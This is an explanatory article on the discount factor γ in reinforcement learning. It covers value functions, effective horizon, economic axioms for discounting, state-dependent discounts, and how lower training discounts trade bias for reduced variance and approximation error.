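# The discount factor in reinforcement learning and the time preferences of trained agents

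## What the discount factor is and what it does

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts compared with an immediate one. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away is worth about 35%. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor, and the designer usually fixes it before training begins. Researchers disagree about what it represents, and the disagreement matters in practice because changing γ can change what the trained agent does.

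### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives the current state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then produces a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) of reaching state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

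A policy gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Training aims to find a policy with a large return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow. How to define that sum depends on whether the task ends.

An episodic task ends and restarts. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives chess as the standard example, since no move affects the next game. A continuing task never ends. Naik's example is a Mars rover that damages a sensor by hitting a rock and has to use that sensor on every later trip. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, add the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and cooling a data centre. They also argue that many tasks with extremely long episodes are episodic in name only.

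In an episodic task the designer can simply add up the rewards. In a continuing task the plain sum can grow without limit, and then it no longer ranks policies: one that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 2 at every step both have an infinite total. Discounting removes the problem. The discounted return from step t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t. That first reward has full weight, and each later one has γ times the weight of the one before. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the policy that earns 1 per step therefore has a return of 10 and the policy that earns 2 has a return of 20, and the second is plainly better. More generally, if no reward is larger in size than some bound R_max, no return is larger in size than R_max/(1−γ).

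At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Whether a definition allows γ = 1 depends on the task. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes on problems that never end, requires γ to be below 1. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) permits γ = 1 when the process has an absorbing state, which it never leaves once entered, or when the designer cares about the average per step, such as a robot's average energy use.

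Economists usually quote a discount rate, the percentage by which value falls per period, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1% per step. But some reinforcement learning papers, including one by Naik and colleagues, use "discount rate" for γ itself.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value function of a policy π, v_π(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action-value function, q_π(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Most algorithms estimate one or the other, because a good estimate of long-run value lets the agent choose well without searching through every possible future.

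What makes the estimation manageable is that a discounted return contains the next one: G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, which has its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv_π(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the average, over the actions the policy may take and the outcomes that may follow, of the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. For the best possible policy a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

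v*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv*(s′)]

An agent that knows v* and the probabilities p needs to look only one step ahead. The action that maximizes the right-hand side is optimal for the whole future, since v*(s′) already accounts for all later rewards.

If the probabilities are known, a computer can solve either equation by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Researchers call this dynamic programming. The smallest example is a single state that leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 each time. The update is V ← 1 + γV. With γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of 0, the next guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and so on, approaching the correct value, 10. With γ = 1, they are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and grow without limit.

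The same thing happens in an MDP of any finite size. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. The update uses the same rewards for both, so the results can differ only through the next states' values, which are multiplied by γ. Neither averaging nor taking a maximum can enlarge the gap, so the new guesses differ by at most γd. If one guess is the true value function, which the update leaves unchanged, then each sweep through the states multiplies the other guess's error by at most γ. After k sweeps, the error is at most γ^k times what it was at the start.

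Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds, although policy evaluation still converges if the policy is certain to reach the end of the episode from every state.

Usually the agent does not know the probabilities and has only its own experience. Temporal-difference learning is the family of methods that solves the Bellman equation from such experience, one observed step at a time. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the simplest version changes its estimate V(s) by

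V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small step size. The bracket is the temporal-difference error: the gap between the old estimate and a new one that combines the reward just received with the current estimate for the next state. If V(s) = 5, r = 1, V(s′) = 6 and γ = 0.9, the new evidence points to 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, the error is 1.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 5.14. Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, applies the same idea to the values of actions and uses the best available action in the next state.

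*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts the geometric convergence of dynamic programming with the slower, sublinear convergence guaranteed for sampled updates. The guarantees for sampled updates also require the agent to explore enough of the states and actions, and they mostly apply to the tabular case, where the algorithm stores a separate number for each state. Large problems need function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network represents the values and cannot fit every state separately. Rawat notes that global convergence guarantees are absent in this setting, and a γ below 1 does not restore them.

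### Effective horizon and half-life

γ is easier to interpret when converted into a number of steps, either an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a discounting agent gives the future the same total weight as an agent that counts 1/(1−γ) steps in full and ignores the rest. The half-life, ln(1/2)/ln γ, is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. When γ is close to 1, the half-life is roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon.

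| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Small changes in the discount factor near 1 affect the horizon far more than large changes at lower values. Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the horizon by 8 steps, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it by 900. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) therefore spaces the discount factors in its experiments by horizon. Its values below 1 run from 0.5 through 0.75, 0.875 and 0.938 up to 0.998, and each value has roughly double the horizon of the one before, from 2 steps to 512.

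Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. A reward at that distance has a little over a third of its full weight, and with γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. A large enough distant reward can be worth more than a small immediate one. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 fifty steps away is worth slightly more than a reward of 5 now.

Both measures also count steps, and a step can be any length of time. For a robot controller that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 means an effective horizon of ten seconds. For a program that orders stock once a day, it means a hundred days. An engineer who doubles the controller's speed has to raise γ from 0.99 to its square root, about 0.995, to keep the same discount per second.

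### When a change in γ changes the best policy

Naik and colleagues illustrate the effect with a nine-state continuing task that contains a single decision. In state 0 the agent can go left or right, and either choice takes it around a five-step loop back to state 0. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, the right loop gives a reward of 2 on its fifth, and all other steps give no reward.

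The first reward in a return has weight 1, so the fifth has weight γ⁴. An agent that always goes left has a return of 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + …, which is 1/(1−γ⁵). An agent that always goes right has a return of 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). The returns have the same denominator because the loops are equally long, so right is better exactly when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.84. (The paper describes the 2 as arriving "after five time steps"; reading this as five full steps of discounting would put the threshold at about 0.87.) At γ = 0.8, the return is 1.49 for left and 1.22 for right. At γ = 0.9, it is 2.44 for left and 3.20 for right.

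Over a long run, though, left earns 1 every five steps and right earns 2, regardless of γ. An algorithm with γ = 0.8 can solve its Bellman equation perfectly and still settle on a policy that collects half the available reward. Naik and colleagues conclude that in algorithms that pick the action with the highest discounted value, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". Naik's lecture *Demystifying Discounting* (2024) makes the same point with a task where left is optimal at γ = 0 and right is optimal at γ = 0.9.

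Raising γ can move an agent away from the more patient option, and the agent's preference can switch more than once as γ rises. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch of a fork gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the left is better below and above that range. At middling values of γ, the gain of 50 has considerable weight and the later loss has noticeably less. As γ approaches 1, the two cancel.

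### Training discount and evaluation discount

So far, γ has been both the discount in the learning algorithm's update rule and the discount in the return used to compare policies. These two values can differ. The training discount is the one the algorithm uses, and the evaluation discount is the one people use to judge the finished policy. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) write the evaluation discount as γ_e and call the training discount the guidance discount factor. In their experiments on small grids, they held γ_e at 0.99 and ran the algorithm with lower training discounts.

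In the two-loop task, an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.8 goes left. Evaluated at 0.99, that policy is worth about 20.4, while going right is worth 39.2, so the mismatch loses nearly half the value. An agent trained at 0.9 goes right, which is also the best policy at 0.99, so the mismatch loses nothing. The values the algorithm learns at 0.9 are wrong for a discount factor of 0.99, but the evaluation considers only the agent's resulting behaviour.

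The evaluation may also omit discounting. Samiei and colleagues trained agents with ten different discount factors and compared them by the reward they collected per episode and per step. In such a comparison, γ is a setting of the algorithm, like the step size. Neither the training discount nor the evaluation discount measures how the trained agent trades present reward against future reward, which is a separate empirical question.

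### Four views of the discount factor

*A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* says in passing that the discount factor "might be given or we might select it ourselves", and much of the dispute is about which of these is true.

One view is that γ is part of the task and expresses what the designer values. The axioms from which the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting can be used to support this view, under which an agent that goes left at γ = 0.8 has made no mistake. Another view is that γ is an aid to learning. The true objective may have a much longer horizon, but a lower γ in training is justified if it leads to a better policy from limited data, as Amit and colleagues found it can. Naik and colleagues argue that designers of continuing tasks should drop the discounted objective and maximise average reward, the reward per step in the long run, which favours the right-hand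 loop and leaves no γ to choose. The remaining view is that no single exponential rate is adequate, either because the weights should follow some other curve or because, as Samiei and colleagues propose, an agent should learn values at several horizons and combine them as the situation requires.

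## The case that the discount factor belongs to the task

If the discount factor is part of the task, different values of γ define different tasks, just as different reward functions do. Tuning γ for better performance would then make no sense, because γ helps define what counts as performance. The best arguments for this view come from economics, where the discount factor describes somebody's preferences.

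### Samuelson's formula and Koopmans's axioms

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted utility model in 1937. It gives a stream of consumption x₁, x₂, x₃, … the value

u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

where u(x) is the satisfaction from consuming x in one period. With rewards in place of satisfactions, this is the discounted return. Samuelson's paper did little to defend the formula as an account of choice over time. According to Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, its main concern was how to measure utility, and choice over time entered only indirectly.

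Koopmans (1960) provided the defence in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He placed simple conditions on a utility function over consumption programmes that run forever. Small changes to a programme should make only small changes to its utility (continuity), and consumption in the first period should matter (sensitivity). What happens in one period should not affect preferences about another (no complementarity), and there should be a best and a worst programme. The last condition, stationarity, is that if two programmes start with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which programme is better. Koopmans proved that these conditions imply impatience, a preference for having the better outcome earlier, at least for broad classes of programmes.

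HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates stationarity with apples. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days. Many people do not choose this way, which is one motive for hyperbolic discounting, covered in a later section.

Koopmans's treatment had technical gaps; for example, his axioms implied that utility is bounded, which he had not foreseen. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repaired these gaps, and its proof shows where the single exponential rate comes from. The proof assumes that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens later. Stationarity extends this independence to all later periods, and a programme's value is then a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each period. At this stage of the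 proof, the weights could still follow any pattern.

Adding the same consumption to the start of two programmes delays everything else in them by one period. The delayed programmes are ranked by V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + …, and stationarity requires this sum to give the same ranking as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …. Two such sums give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Hence V₂ = γV₁, V₃ = γV₂ and so on, with the same γ each time. Writing u for V₁ gives Samuelson's formula.

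It remains to show that γ is below 1. Let R be the value of consuming the same thing forever, so that R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be 0 for every level of consumption, so consumption would not matter. If γ were above 1, R = u/(1−γ) would fall as u rises. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. Requiring that the very distant future have little influence on preferences rules out this case.

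HET Website points out that sensitivity has ethical content when the periods are generations. A planner who gave no weight to any single generation could starve the first one in return for a tiny improvement that lasts forever. Similarly, if only the long-run average counts in a continuing task, no finite stretch of steps matters, however bad. A designer who cares about the first thousand steps of an endless task thus has a principled reason to discount. But the axioms determine only the shape of the weights. They are compatible with both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999, so the designer has to choose the value.

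### Discounting as a chance of ending

A designer can also have a reason to discount without any preference for early rewards. Suppose the designer wants the largest expected total, but after each reward the process ends for good with probability 1−γ. The agent receives the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. The expected total is

E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

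where each expectation refers to the same process without the risk of ending. This is exactly the expected discounted return of the process that never ends. The equality holds from every state and under every policy, so the two problems have the same value functions and the same optimal policies. In the two-loop task, for example, an agent that faces a 20% risk of ending after each step would reach the right loop's reward only 41% of the time, and going left would be correct.

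If γ is the probability that the process continues after each step, the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the expected number of rewards before the process ends. With γ = 0.99, the process has a 1% chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states the same relation in continuous time. It uses the hazard rate λ, the risk per unit of time that the process ends before the agent can collect a future reward. If λ is constant, the probability of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to γ^t gives γ = e^(−λ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.01005 per step.

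The equivalence holds only under three conditions. The hazard must be constant and known, since uncertainty about it leads to other discount curves. The designer must care only about the expected total. A run that may stop at any moment can end with a total far from its expected value, and a designer who dislikes that variation would not consider the two problems equivalent. The agent's behaviour must also not affect the risk. A rover is more likely to fail on a steep slope than on flat ground, but with a constant γ its rewards lose weight equally fast on both, so the agent has no reason to avoid the slope. Discounting can represent the danger only if γ is lower on the slope.

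### Discounts that vary with the state

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) proposed a formalism that separates the environment (states, actions and transition probabilities) from the task a designer sets within it. The task consists of the policies under consideration, a reward function, a measure of how much the user cares about each state, and a discount function γ(s, a, s′), which assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1. A later reward is weighted by the product of the discounts on the transitions before it.

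A constant γ and an episodic task are both special cases of a discount that depends on the transition. White's example is a chain of three states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and leaving the last state returns the agent to the start. If the discount is 0 on that final transition and 1 on all the others, the return for one episode excludes rewards from the next, and the designer needs no artificial end state. White's convergence results allow a discount of 1 almost everywhere, as long as the policy has some chance of making a transition with a discount below 1.

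White also tested the effect of the discount function on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step costs 1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning costs extra, and twice as much with the passenger aboard. The streets and rewards stayed the same, and only the discount changed:

- With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi approached the passenger from a direction that suited the rest of the trip. It completed the trip with a total reward of −7.7.
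- With a discount of 0 on the pickup, the taxi turned as little as possible on the way to the passenger and made more of the expensive turns afterwards, for a total of −8.
- With a discount of 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, it never delivered the passenger. It kept leaving and coming back, because each return cut off all later costs from the calculation.

White shows that a variable discount is useful. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rational preferences may require one. Most earlier derivations of discounting, Pitis notes, assumed outcomes without chance, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually acts under uncertainty. Pitis therefore considers preferences over "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with the policy that the agent will follow from there, and over lotteries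 between prospects. Seven axioms describe a rational set of preferences:

1. Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. If A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
3. If A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.
4. No prospect is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
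5. If two policies lead to the same behaviour and outcomes from a given state, they are equally good there, whatever they would do in situations that never arise.
6. The ranking of plans for the next step onwards is the same before and after the agent commits to its present action.
7. Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced. They guarantee a numerical utility U whose expected value ranks all the lotteries, and which is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The sixth axiom brings in time. Before and after the action, the agent ranks its later plans in the same order, so the two utilities can differ only in zero point and unit. In other words, one is a constant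 plus a positive multiple of the other:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the plan for later steps. The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount. This is a Bellman equation, but the multiplier can differ between states and actions. Koopmans obtained a single rate because he also assumed that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on later consumption, and Pitis makes no such assumption.

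Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb. The middle column below shows the utility the designer assigns to each course of action. For the last column, Pitis fixed γ at 0.9 and chose rewards that reproduce the first five utilities.

| Course of action | Utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
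|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, jump after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The last two values are wrong, and their order is reversed. No other constant γ fixes this. To match the utilities of 60 and 70, a step on the high path must have a reward of 60 − 70γ, and a step on the middle path a reward of 70 − 80γ. The second is larger for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path always appears better. Variable discounts can fit all the utilities, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 for each step on the middle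 path. These preferences violate none of the seven axioms, though perhaps no real designer has them.

The multiplier can exceed 1. In a variant of the example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and the multiplier for trying is 1.2. If the agent jumps to the low path whenever it slips, and that outcome is worth 80, its utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U is 182.5. The sum stays finite because the chance of remaining on the high path shrinks faster than the compounded multiplier grows. Only the seventh axiom limits Γ, by requiring that discounting prevail in the long run. Earlier economists derived an upper limit of 1 by assuming that every imaginable sequence has a finite utility, including endless repetition of one action. Pitis replies that an agent does not need to evaluate impossible sequences, such as a chess game in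 which a player makes the same opening move forever.

### Preferences that do not require impatience

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar equation from a different starting point. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which this is true. They need the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding a transition t before each of two possible futures, A and B, must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which may depend on t but not on A or B. When γ(t) = 1, delaying both futures leaves the preference just as strong.

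Preferences meet these conditions exactly when some reward function and some discount function with values from 0 to 1 represent them. The discount can be 1 on every transition, so these axioms do not imply impatience. This is possible because, for endless tasks, Bowling and colleagues call one policy at least as good as another if its expected sum is at least as large for every sufficiently long finite run. By this test, a policy with a higher average reward is at least as good as one with a lower average, even if both sums grow without limit. Koopmans instead gave each infinite programme a utility. Whether rationality requires γ < 1 therefore depends on how one compares infinite futures, and neither method is obviously right.

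The paper also distinguishes the designer's preferences from the agent's algorithm. The designer can multiply the discounts into the rewards before the agent receives them. The agent then maximises a plain sum with no γ, and discounting belongs entirely to the task.

### Any γ can have the same best policy

One of Pitis's own results seems to undermine the view that γ states what the designer wants. Take any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and have an optimal policy, and choose any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1. There is then exactly one reward function for which the ordinary discounted problem assigns the correct utility to optimal behaviour, and to every single action followed by optimal behaviour. Writing U* for the utility under the optimal policy, this reward is

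R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

Pitis calls the result the "optimizing MDP". If γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99 can lead to the same best policy, γ alone cannot represent a preference.

The last column of the cliff table, the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9, shows the limit of the result. The courses of action with at most one mistake all have correct values, but the two that repeat a mistake forever are in the wrong order. This matters because training often ends before an agent finds the optimal policy. An agent might have learned only to compare staying on the high path with jumping once and staying on the middle path. In the optimizing MDP these are worth −30 and −20, so it jumps. With the variable discounts they are worth 50 and −2. Pitis derived a formula for the gap between value and utility, but the formula does not rule out such reversals.

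There is also a practical obstacle, since the designer must know U* to write down the reward, and anyone who knows U* has already solved the problem. In nearly all applications the rewards are held fixed, and a change in γ can then still change the best policy. The result therefore corrects the view only modestly, by showing that the reward and the discount together express a preference. If the designer has a complete ranking of good and bad behaviour, it also determines the discount function, unless the designer is indifferent between all futures.

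### Whether designers have a time preference

All these results concern designers who already have preferences about timing, and most designers of reinforcement learning systems do not seem to have any. According to Rawat, economists put much of their effort into specifying an objective and estimating it from data, while engineers typically take the objective as given and work on computing a good policy. An economist who reports a discount factor is making a claim about somebody's preferences, but an engineer who sets γ = 0.99 for a video game usually is not, and judges the agent by its score.

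Tang, Rowland and colleagues observe in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that in practice the training discount often differs from the evaluation discount. Even White's taxi study fits this pattern, since it compared discount functions by the total reward of a trip and by the number of successful trips in 100 steps. The discount of 0.1 at the pickup did not mean that the rest of the journey mattered only a tenth as much. White recommends such discounts partly because they make learning easier by dividing a task into subtasks.

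People would also find it hard to state a preference precisely enough. Few could say whether a γ of 0.990 or 0.991 describes their wishes, but Pitis points out that raising γ from the first to the second increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%.

In some tasks, though, the discount comes from facts about the world. Interest is the clearest case. If money earns 5% a year, a profit of 105 next year is worth 100 today, and a program that acts once a day should use a γ of about 0.99987, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 20 years. A program that ordered stock daily with γ = 0.99 would give a profit one year away less than 3% of the weight of the same profit today, which no ordinary interest rate could justify. So even when the task itself calls for discounting, the correct γ may be far closer to 1 than the one in the algorithm.

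The discount factor can also represent a real risk of failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) gives the example of an employee of a used-car dealership who chooses where to buy cars, where γ is a constant chance that the business continues. The designer must count such a risk only once. If a simulator already ends each run with probability 1% per step and the algorithm also applies γ = 0.99, the combined discount is about 0.98, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

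In the same example, cars lose value while they stand on the lot, but this depreciation gives no reason to change γ. Dohmen and Trivedi prove that if every asset depreciates at the same constant rate after purchase, the depreciation multiplies all rewards by the same number, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Some tasks also have deadlines, but a constant γ represents them badly. If a task ends after exactly ten steps, all ten rewards count in full and later ones count for nothing. With γ = 0.9, which has an effective horizon of ten steps, the tenth reward has only 39% of its weight, so an agent would take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 on the tenth step. White's formalism can express the deadline exactly, with a discount of 1 before it and 0 when it arrives, if the state includes the time remaining. When a designer scores a game by its final total, there is no interest rate,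 no constant failure risk and often no deadline to justify discounting, so the designer can defend γ = 0.99 only by its effect on training.

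## The case that the discount factor is an aid to learning

A designer who scores a game by its undiscounted final total can still have a good reason to train with γ = 0.99. If γ is an aid to learning, setting it lower in training than in evaluation deliberately introduces bias, because the agent is trained on a slightly wrong objective. However, the agent can learn that objective more reliably from limited or noisy experience. The best training discount then depends on the data and the algorithm as well as the task.

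### How discounting reduces noise

An agent learns from sampled returns, and each sample contains the luck in every reward that follows. Suppose the rewards are independent and each has variance v. Multiplying a random quantity by γ^t multiplies its variance by γ^(2t), so the variance of the return is

v + γ²v + γ⁴v + … = v/(1−γ²)

If rewards are independent and each has variance v, the variance of the discounted return is v/(1−γ²). This is about 5v at γ = 0.9, 50v at 0.99 and 500v at 0.999. If an action raises the next reward by 1 and has no other effect, its advantage over the alternative is 1 at every γ, but the agent needs nearly ten times as many samples to detect it at 0.99 as at 0.9. Correlated rewards can increase the variance further. In the extreme case where one random reward repeats at every step, the variance is v/(1−γ)², which is 100v at 0.9 and 10,000v at 0.99.

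However, discounting makes the agent undervalue late consequences. If an action gives a reward of 1 now and −2 after 200 steps, its true total is −1. At γ = 0.99 the later loss gets only 13% of its full weight, so the action appears to be worth about 0.73. More data would reduce the noise in this estimate but not correct the error.

### Generalized advantage estimation

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) make this trade explicitly. Their objective is the undiscounted total reward of an episode, and they call γ a "variance reduction parameter". Their algorithm is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that turned out better than usual more probable. The advantage function, A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s), measures how much better than usual an action is.

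Let χ(l) be the difference that an action makes to the expected reward l steps later. The undiscounted advantage is χ(0) + χ(1) + χ(2) + …, while the discounted advantage is χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …. Discounting therefore largely removes effects that occur much more than 1/(1−γ) steps after the action. If the action no longer affects rewards by then, estimating the removed terms would only have added noise.

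The algorithm has to estimate the advantage from experience. If δ_t is the temporal-difference error at step t, the generalized advantage estimate is

δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ is a second parameter between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the sum collapses to the observed discounted return minus V(s_t), which is correct on average for the discounted problem but noisy. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, which has much less noise but depends heavily on the accuracy of the value function V.

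Although γ and λ appear as a product, they cause different errors. Lowering λ introduces bias only to the extent that V is inaccurate, whereas lowering γ introduces bias even if V is perfect, because the values then leave out part of the future reward. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, and suggest that this difference in bias is the likely reason.

In their test on balancing a pole on a cart, episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, but γ between 0.96 and 0.99, an effective horizon of 25 to 100 steps, gave the best results after 20 rounds of training. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, the best values were between 0.99 and 0.995. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the effective horizon was one to two seconds in episodes of up to 20 seconds. A later section covers experiments on whether reduced noise fully explains such gains in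 PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

### Approximation error and the Tetris result

Function approximation causes errors even without noise. Petrik and Scherrer (2008) studied this case in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* after a surprising result in Tetris. A cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. But training with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 produced a player that cleared slightly more than 20,000 lines per game, compared with about 4,000 for γ = 1, even though the lower values have effective horizons of only six to eight pieces.

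To explain the result, they split the loss from a lower training discount γ into two parts. The discount error comes from solving a problem with γ instead of the evaluation discount γ_e. The approximation error comes from solving that problem imperfectly. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the bounds are

discount error ≤ R_max (γ_e − γ) / [(1−γ_e)(1−γ)]

approximation error ≤ 2γεR_max / (1−γ)³

where ε is the error of a single update as a fraction of the largest possible return. The cube arises because larger values bring larger errors, which then build up over repeated updates and over repeated decisions. The paper's example has γ_e = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 10, for which the formulas give these bounds:

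| Training discount | Discount error | Approximation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 67 | 5 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The sum is smallest when γ is about 0.77. But returns in this example lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100, and a bound of 180 is uninformative. Petrik and Scherrer themselves show that such bounds are very loose near γ = 1 and do not fully explain the Tetris result.

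They propose another explanation based on how often rewards arrive. A Tetris row has ten squares and a piece has four, so a player clears a line only about once every 2.5 pieces, while the value function adds some error at every step. Lowering γ should then remove more error than reward. This is plausible, but they left a closer study of the errors to future work. They advise using the theory for a first guess at γ and then searching for the best value by trial.

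### Why limited data favour a shorter horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that can plan perfectly but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. The agent treats its estimates as correct when it plans. A long plan combines many estimates, so the policy that looks best may look that way because of errors in them. This is overfitting, as happens when a statistical model is too flexible for its data.

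A lower γ makes the agent less flexible by shrinking the set of policies it could choose. For fixed rewards, let Π_γ be the set of policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if no actions tie, Π_γ contains a single policy. The set grows as γ rises and never loses a policy, because a policy that is optimal at a low γ is also optimal at a higher γ in a slower version of the same environment, where each action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. With 10 states and 2 actions, Π_γ contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same best reward.

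With n observations of each state and action, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R_max (γ_e − γ) / [(1−γ_e)(1−γ)] + [2R_max / (1−γ)²] · √[ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / 2n]

where |S|, |A| and |Π_γ| are the numbers of states, actions and policies in the set. The discount error, on the left of the plus sign, is the same as in Petrik and Scherrer's analysis and falls as γ rises. The estimation error, on the right, grows with γ and shrinks with more data. With few data the estimation error dominates and a low γ gives the better bound, and as n increases the best γ moves towards γ_e. One motive for schedules that raise γ during training, which the next section covers, is that an agent's data accumulate in the same way.

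This bound is also very conservative. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 100, so keeping the bound on the estimation error constant would take at least 10,000 times as much data.

The experiments provide better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions and judged every policy at γ_e = 0.99. The agent received 5 to 50 runs of random behaviour, each 10 steps long. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ grew with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. In a related test, raising γ kept improving performance in the estimated model but eventually worsened it in the true environment, as expected from overfitting.

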